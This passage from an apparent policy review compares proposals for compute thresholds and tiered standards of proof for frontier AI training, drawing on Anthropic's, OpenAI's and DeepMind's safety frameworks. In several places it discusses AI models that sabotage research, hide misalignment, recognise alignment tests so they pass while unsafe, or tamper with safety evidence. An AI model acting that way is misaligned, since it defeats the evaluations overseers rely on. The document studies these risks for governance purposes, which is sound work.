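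Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international laboratory. The treaty they propose has one compute threshold, which national AI safety institutes would set and revise. Above it, the institutes would test models at intervals during development and would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable. They could also ask for a safety case showing that risks were below quantified limits. As an example of such a limit, the paper cites American nuclear regulators' goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor each year.

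This standard of proof stays the same for every model above the threshold. States would have to pause a run if the institutes determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would also need to settle whether a run could continue if the institutes weren't convinced that the model was safe but couldn't show that it was dangerous. That could be the usual case with new kinds of model.

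Other researchers in the review disagree about this. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they can step in. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a bioweapon, but passing the test doesn't show that it can. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would be hard to dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

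Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Ideally, a developer would show that it understood how its model reached conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that this isn't possible in practice and suggest broader risk assessments instead. This is a large concession, because the available evidence would then partly determine the standard.

### Limits on computation without a standard of proof

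In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that divides training runs into tiers but does not require stronger evidence for higher tiers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs.

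To get a training run approved, a developer would hand over all its training code and data, plus an estimate of the computation involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could examine copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying behaviour.

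Yet the developer would never have to make a claim about the probability of harm. Inspectors would check whether the run followed the rules, which is much easier to establish than whether the model will be safe. The treaty would treat unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues considered licensing and rejected it. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they're right, a high standard of proof would be useless or worse, because developers couldn't produce the evidence and regulators might approve a training run based on evidence that only looked good. A ban has the same effect as requiring a probability of safety that nobody can reach. The researchers acknowledge that it would also stop some models that would have been safe and useful.

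They explain their numbers more fully than either of the schemes that grade evidence. The 10^24 limit is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model (3 × 10^24). It is also below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, which leaves a margin in case algorithms improve. Models trained with 10^22 have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to reach that figure by accident. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would reach Miotti and Wasil's 10^21 in less than a day but take about 20 years to reach PauseAI's 10^25.

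Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Computation is easier to measure but doesn't always match capability. Tern would be 1,000 times over the limit even if it were bad at breaking into networks. A model that reached the same abilities with 10^23 FLOP would escape the ban, although inspectors could refuse or pause its training run.

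The proposal cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and runs smaller than that need no approval. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and let officials lower the thresholds.

Like Aguirre, they would apply their strictest test of evidence when states considered lifting the restrictions. Possible conditions include several years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it. States could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold. The United States and China would each have a veto over changes.

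### American proposals in 2026

The 2026 proposals closest to a tiered scheme still don't require more evidence for more capable models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. Sexton calls the system "tiered" because people who defend critical infrastructure would get access to a model before everyone else.

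Sexton is mainly worried about arbitrary decisions. In June 2026 the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. A mandatory review would at least apply to every company, but officials could still make arbitrary decisions if nobody had settled how much evidence they need to call a model safe. The memo doesn't propose a standard.

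*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Government agencies would have six months to write a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards for each, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk. The agencies would decide where the levels fall, so the framework has no thresholds to justify yet. It also does not require examiners to be more certain about the most hazardous models, where a mistake would matter most.

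In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a standard that rises over time. The rules would cover any developer that has begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That compute threshold is 100 times the one at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A regulator would set minimum standards for these developers' safety policies and review them periodically, and the public's safety margin could never shrink.

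If the most capable models keep improving, a standard that rises with each review may roughly keep up with them. But it could also hold a company's smaller models to rules written for its strongest one.

ARI comes closest to a standard of proof when it asks developers to explain why their tests for each risk are sufficient. It also divides the burden of proof in an unusual way, since the same doubt about a model could be enough to stop its developer but not enough to justify a government order to halt it. If people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop until the dispute is resolved. But a government emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it, and the court should uphold it only on "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

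## How have AI companies linked evidence to capability?

Companies have mostly promised stronger safeguards for more capable models and said much less about how good the evidence must be. Anthropic is the best case to study because it published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research institute GovAI published.

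### The first levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the American biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic singled out its promise to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its models became too capable for it to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also said that higher levels would require increasingly strict demonstrations of safety, which is close to a rising standard of proof.

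The first version included some numerical rules about evidence. Anthropic would test its models every three months, spend 1% of compute on drawing out their best performance, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the next dangerous capability. It dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it never designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold figure.

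### The affirmative case

The second version separated capabilities from safeguards. A capability threshold determined when protections had to become stricter, and "ASL" now meant a package of protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards | Affirmative case about misaligned goals |
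|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons | ASL-3 limits on use and ASL-3 security | Not required |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4, not yet defined | Not required |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security | Required |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | At least ASL-4 security | Expected |

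Anthropic promised an affirmative case explaining how it had made the risks from misaligned goals acceptable. The case would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

The kind of evidence Anthropic needed depended on the capability threshold. For ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse, it had to show that its defences would hold up against outsiders. At the AI R&D thresholds, it also had to address what the model itself might try to do. Only the security requirement clearly rose from AI R&D-4 to AI R&D-5, and Anthropic did not promise a more convincing case at the higher threshold.

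### When Anthropic could not rule a threshold out

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that each new model was far enough below the next capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic applied this rule to the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

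The policy then required more evidence. Anthropic had to assess whether its limits on use would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and whether its security would stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. It also had to check that the model did not need ASL-4.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's restrictions) than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but a company that writes its own standard can relax it shortly before having to meet it.

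On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like. Although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had written a similar report about its summer 2025 models as practice for future obligations, and concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible".

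So outsiders got at least some of what an affirmative case would have contained, even though Anthropic never declared that the threshold had been crossed, and two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the escalating levels with recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" at each capability threshold that it has contained the danger. Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a name for its existing protections but stopped listing the controls that future models would need.

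One reason for the change was that lists of required controls had turned out to be "overly rigid", as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts it. In principle, a developer can now use any precautions it can show to work, which shifts the focus from safeguards towards evidence. But an argument is harder to audit than a list of controls, because two competent reviewers may disagree about how strong it is. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

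Another reason was competition. If one developer paused while the others kept going, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a decent argument against one company holding itself to a very high standard. It is a much weaker argument against a regulator holding every company to the same standard, although the regulator may have no power over rivals in other countries.

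The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. As Williams and Freund recount, crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The rule about treating doubtful models as though they had crossed should have helped, but Anthropic itself decided whether the doubt was serious enough to apply it.

A government scheme would have the same weakness if it used developers' own tests to assign planned runs to tiers. The problem would be worse if requirements rose more sharply between tiers. A developer has little reason to dispute a borderline result if crossing the cut-off means a month of extra paperwork, but a strong reason to find the tests inconclusive if it means a two-year delay.

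### GovAI's criticisms and partial defence

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else because it would have cost the company a lot. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release wouldn't have the same effect.

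Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the update more closely, particularly because it introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which should make Anthropic more transparent. The loss of the pause commitment worried them less partly because it had never been unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Keeping the commitment and then using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund also doubted that the company would ever have paused. They conclude that it is better to be honest about the constraints than to keep promises that nobody will follow.

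They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or a requirement that its board approve the release of models above a certain capability. Independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, so the company will mostly be "grading its own homework". Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports.

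Another complaint was that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that no company can solve the problem alone. It has since done more. In November 2026 its chief executive proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would limit the pace of AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The defence works better for the pause than for the affirmative case. Anthropic could have kept its promise to write an affirmative case whatever its rivals did, since writing an argument doesn't require anyone to stop work. It replaced that promise with Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover all its public models and some it uses only internally. These should produce more evidence more often, but a bad result no longer has a fixed consequence, because the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy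 decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

### The gradient in version 3.4

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. The middle column below gives its recommendations for the industry, and the right-hand column gives what Anthropic plans to do on its own.

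| Threshold | What a developer should argue | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new types | Well-funded teams will not become significantly more likely to do so either | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
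| Has enough access and skill that serious sabotage is plausible | The AI will not use sabotage to make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | Describe the capabilities, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Neither outsiders, employees nor the AI itself will be likely to cause a catastrophe | Research better security, log and monitor AI development, test alignment and publish reviewed Risk Reports |

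Every row requires a "strong argument", so that wording doesn't raise the standard of proof as capability increases. The weapons rows differ mainly in which attackers the defences have to stop, with small teams in the first row and well-resourced ones in the second. Stopping well-resourced teams will probably require security good enough to keep out state-backed thieves. In the last row, the developer also has to consider its own chief executive as a possible threat. It is harder to support a claim that defences will stop stronger attackers, but requiring that claim still mostly means requiring stronger safeguards.

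In the two rows about misbehaving AI, the developer does need better evidence. When sabotage is merely plausible, Anthropic thinks the case can be "relatively simple" and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of capability tests, restrictions on the model's access, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

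Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 combines an inability argument with other arguments in its case about misalignment. The first of the case's eight main claims is the inability argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment.

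Once AI can automate research, the recommendation changes to "very high evidentiary standards". The concern here is manipulation of the evidence, rather than the usual one about the size of the harm. AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and they might be good at manipulating the results. Developers should therefore check thoroughly whether AI has tampered with the key evidence.

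Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as probable if the model is safe. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and pass it half the time, a pass is only 1.9 times as probable. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of safety to 95% in the first case, but only to about 66% in the second. The developer therefore needs much more evidence to reach the same confidence, even though the possible harm hasn't changed.

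Anthropic gives no figure for the risk limit or for what it means by "very high" confidence. Developers can infer that they should aim for more confidence, but a reviewer who wanted 99% and one who wanted 99.99% could both claim to be applying the standard.

### What binds the company

Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports and to keeping its ASL-3 protections or something at least as strong, but it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also has a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets to be graded against rather than hard commitments.

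The strong argument becomes an obligation in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

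These conditions are hard to meet because Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals' secret plans before it must make a strong argument about its own model, and it concedes that it will often lack that information. In the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some are less careful, neither obligation applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The board can change the whole policy after consulting the Trust.

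### The threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic has already had to apply the top threshold. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of ninefold growth into one, for an 81-fold gain.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the company's stock market filing. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that conclusion uncertain.

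Some outsiders thought the threshold might already have been crossed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that this had happened by July. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain rather than an 81-fold one. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold had been crossed.

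This episode somewhat supports the argument about incentives. Under version 3.4, Anthropic no longer has to pause when it declares the threshold crossed, and it made the declaration based on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. But the declaration appeared in a document meant to warn investors about risks, where leaving out bad news can be costly, so the new policy may not be the only reason for it. The public also can't check the decision properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

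It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. If a forecast about future models met the threshold, such a model may not exist yet. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any security incident and could be extended. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making models more capable. The company had also paused the general release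 of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's training delay shows that a frontier company can postpone training a model, even in a close race. But Anthropic decided how long to wait, and the main purpose of the delay was to improve safeguards. A regulator applying a standard of proof would also have to decide what the company must show before training could begin.

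### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. OpenAI promised safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk before it released a High model, and promised them during development as well for a Critical model.

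An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence about capabilities and safeguards at both levels. The higher level required this evidence earlier, but its standard for "sufficiently" was no stricter. For approving training runs, requiring evidence earlier is more useful than applying a stricter test only once the model is finished.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended stronger security for some capabilities than for others, with the strictest level for models that could automate AI research. A model that reached one of the framework's critical capability levels needed a safety case before public release, and a model with advanced AI research capabilities also needed one before large-scale use inside the company. Here too, a more dangerous capability meant tighter security and more situations that required a safety case, but the case itself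 only had to show that the risk was acceptable.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Its standard, like Anthropic's, could therefore fall because of a rival's actions, even if its own model had not become safer.

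## How can a training run be assigned to a tier before the model exists?

Company policies mostly apply to models that engineers can already test. A body that approves training runs has to choose a tier before there is anything to test, so it must base its first choice on a forecast. The forecast can draw on how much computation the developer plans to use, general patterns linking computation to performance, results from smaller trial models, and the developer's expectations.

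### Planned computation

Developers can calculate how much compute a run will use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they will run. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that speed, Tern, the imaginary 10^27 FLOP model, would need 100,000 A100s for about a year. Outsiders, such as a company that rents out the chips, can check the total without learning the developer's secrets.

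Total training compute predicts capability better at the frontier than elsewhere. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on a broad multiple-choice exam for 809 models released up to March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

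Even after allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On a hard maths test, the factor was 186. The compute thresholds for the Future of Life Institute's top two tiers differ by only a factor of ten, so two runs that use the same amount of compute could easily belong in different tiers.

Compute predicts capability much better when the training method stays the same. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied two families of models, each trained in much the same way at several sizes. For each model, they estimated the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which it would fail half of its attempts. Within the families, compute explained about 91% of the variation in that length (on logarithmic scales). They don't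 consider two families decisive. If the pattern holds, a body could compare a planned run with the same developer's earlier ones, but a developer trying to get ahead has a strong reason to change its methods, which would make the comparison less reliable.

### From trial models to the full run

A scaling law is a curve that engineers fit to small training runs and extend to large ones. It works well for loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text, but abilities are harder to extrapolate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

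Some researchers think these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and a model has to get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Reliability on each step improved steadily, but anyone who tested only the first version would have seen almost no danger.

Smooth improvement with scale may not be the usual pattern. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

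Forecasting methods have improved since then. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with small models that score near zero by giving them varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution. They then fitted one curve to all the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the answer between 0 and 1. The small models supply a, b and c. Setting H to zero and C to the size of the planned run gives the forecast.

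One test used models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP to forecast how a model 1,000 times larger would do on school maths problems. The large model scored 25.9%. The new method's forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law predicted about half the true score, 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

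This is real progress, but the method needs correct solutions to the test problems. Solutions to problems about biological weapons would be dangerous to write down, and solutions to problems about new kinds of cyberattack may not be known.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way of using small models to predict whether models trained with up to four times more compute will have an ability. For Tern, the trial model would have to take 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is itself a frontier training run. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast a dangerous skill, cybersecurity, along with software engineering and AI research. But their chosen method starts from a model's release date, so it would give the same answer for every frontier model due in the same month.

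### The developer's own forecast

The developer knows things that outsiders don't, including the quality of its data, its latest algorithms and how much further training it plans after the main run. This knowledge matters because Mertens and colleagues estimate that one large developer gets about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do.

The developer also benefits from a low forecast. An approving body could require it to register a forecast, with a range of error, before every large run, and then score the forecast against the result. Weather forecasters earn trust this way, but they make predictions every day. A company may train only a few frontier models before its methods change and its old record is of little use.

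### What breaks the link between compute and capability

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year in its 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^26 FLOP in a year. The same drop would take over three years at the twofold rate and about seven months at the fiftyfold rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold per year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be sixtyfold.

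These gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. In its experiments, a newer design beat an older one by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An improvement that looks modest in trial models could therefore be much larger in the full run.

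Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. In early 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling its models using roughly 16 million queries from 24,000 accounts, according to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026).

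Developers with much less compute have stayed fairly close to the frontier, whatever part distillation plays in this. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet by October 2026, a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*).

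Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, has weakened the link between training compute and capability at the frontier too. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into training after the main run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but that advice now looks out of date.

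Finally, users can get more out of a finished model by using more computation on each problem. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that repeated attempts can greatly increase both capabilities and risks. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked can therefore do much more with the model than the 2% suggests, and training compute does not measure this added capability.

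### Should compute be the first filter?

Heim and Koessler think compute is the best first filter for deciding which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, though they call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. The test results would then help decide which precautions each model needs. Risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger, but they come too late or cost too much to serve as the first filter.

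Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab at the AI company Cohere, was far more critical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as concluding that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on Hooker's essay, argues that compute doesn't determine capability and capability doesn't determine risk. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. Thresholds could burden harmless large models, miss dangerous small ones and encourage developers to manipulate their compute figures.

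The Llama example is weaker evidence against a filter for frontier models than it seems. It shows that a newer small model can beat an older large one, but the filter fails only if a model below its threshold has abilities that are dangerous for its time. GPT-5 is a stronger counterexample, though a filter set with some margin would have caught both it and its predecessor. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, small companies would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly aren't dangerous.

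Hooker's criticism is much stronger against using compute to set the tiers. A filter does little harm if it sends too many models to the next stage, but a cut-off between tiers must be neither much too high nor much too low. Compute seems good enough for deciding who must apply for approval, but not how much they must prove. Even when compute is used only as a filter, the threshold will need regular adjustment. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which could overwhelm a small team of assessors.

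### Sorting the same model several times

The first tier will sometimes be wrong, so the body needs chances to correct it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting each model by expected harm at several points in its life.

| Stage | What assessors can examine | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main run | Planned compute, data and design | A preliminary tier, immediate protection against theft, and plans for later precautions |
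| During the main run | Saved copies of the unfinished model | More precautions if its abilities exceed the forecast |
| After the main run | The base model and the methods planned for improving it | A fuller estimate of the risk |
| During and after further training | The improved model, including gains from more computation at use | More precautions, or a decision to consider release |
| After release | New attackers, new ways round the safeguards and new tools that extend the model | A higher tier if the risk has grown |

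Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer below each cut-off, so that borderline models don't end up in too low a tier. The buffer would be wider in the higher tiers and wherever measurements were poor. Anyone who wanted to shrink it in the higher tiers would face a higher burden of proof.

The memo mainly ties precautions to these stages, but a body could also tie permission to them by approving a run only up to a set point. Training would then pause until tests confirmed that the model still belonged in its tier. Forecasts should be better by then, because assessors can study the model's own progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a method that predicts a model's later results from its earlier ones. Its average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard scaling law.

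An ability could appear between two stopping points, and tests of an unfinished model will miss whatever reinforcement learning adds later. Idle chips are expensive, and by the last stop the developer will have spent most of its budget, so there will be strong pressure to let it finish the run. Someone could also steal the unfinished model, so the body should require security suited to the highest plausible tier from the first day, even if it asks for less evidence at first.

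### A run just below the cut-off

Suppose the high tier begins at 100 points on a test of dangerous capability. A developer forecasts that its next model, Plover, will score 95. Errors in past forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, so Plover has a 20% chance of passing 100.

The body could assign Plover to its most likely tier, the low one, or to its highest plausible tier. Suppose that putting a run in too high a tier wastes $500 million on unnecessary evidence and delay, while putting one in too low a tier adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. The table shows the results for 100 runs like Plover. In the last row, every run starts in the low tier but with high-tier security, which costs an extra $100 million per run. Tests at a stopping point then catch 18 of the 20 runs that belong in the high tier, but wrongly move up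 8 of the other 80. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Runs left in too low a tier | Runs put in too high a tier | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely tier | 20 | 0 | $200 billion |
| Highest plausible tier | 0 | 80 | $40 billion |
| Low tier, then sort again at a stopping point | 2 | 8 | $34 billion |

Assigning each run to its highest plausible tier is much better here than the other simple rule, even though it puts four runs in five in the wrong tier. That result depends on the costs, and the two rules would cost the same overall if unnecessary delay cost $2.5 billion. Sorting the runs again does slightly better, but only because the tests are so accurate. If they caught 17 of the 20 runs instead of 18, the total cost would rise to $44 billion, which is more than it would cost to put every run in the high tier from the start.

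The body must also define "plausible". If any chance at all counted, every frontier run would go in the top tier. With the original costs, the high tier is worth using when the chance of passing the cut-off is above about 5%, which corresponds to a forecast of 90 or more. The safety buffer should therefore be ten points wide. If better methods halved the forecasting error, a five-point buffer would be enough and Plover could narrowly stay in the low tier. This would give developers an incentive to improve their forecasts, but also to exaggerate their precision.

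### Staying below the line

A developer can also get under the cut-off by shrinking a run slightly, with little loss of capability. Mertens and colleagues estimate that reducing a run from 1.2 × 10^27 to 0.99 × 10^27 FLOP would lower a model's exam score from 50% to about 48%. Many developers would accept that to avoid a year of extra scrutiny. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade because using less compute generally produces a less capable model, but this reasoning applies to large cuts, not small ones.

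They could also split the run by training one model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, then using another 6 × 10^26 FLOP to turn it into a second model. A rule that adds up all the compute behind a model would deal with this, and the EU's AI Act already counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Other workarounds are harder to prevent. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to run a model. A full count of the compute behind a model could in principle cover the first three, if the developer had honest records for parts made by someone else, but it would not include the compute used to run the finished model.

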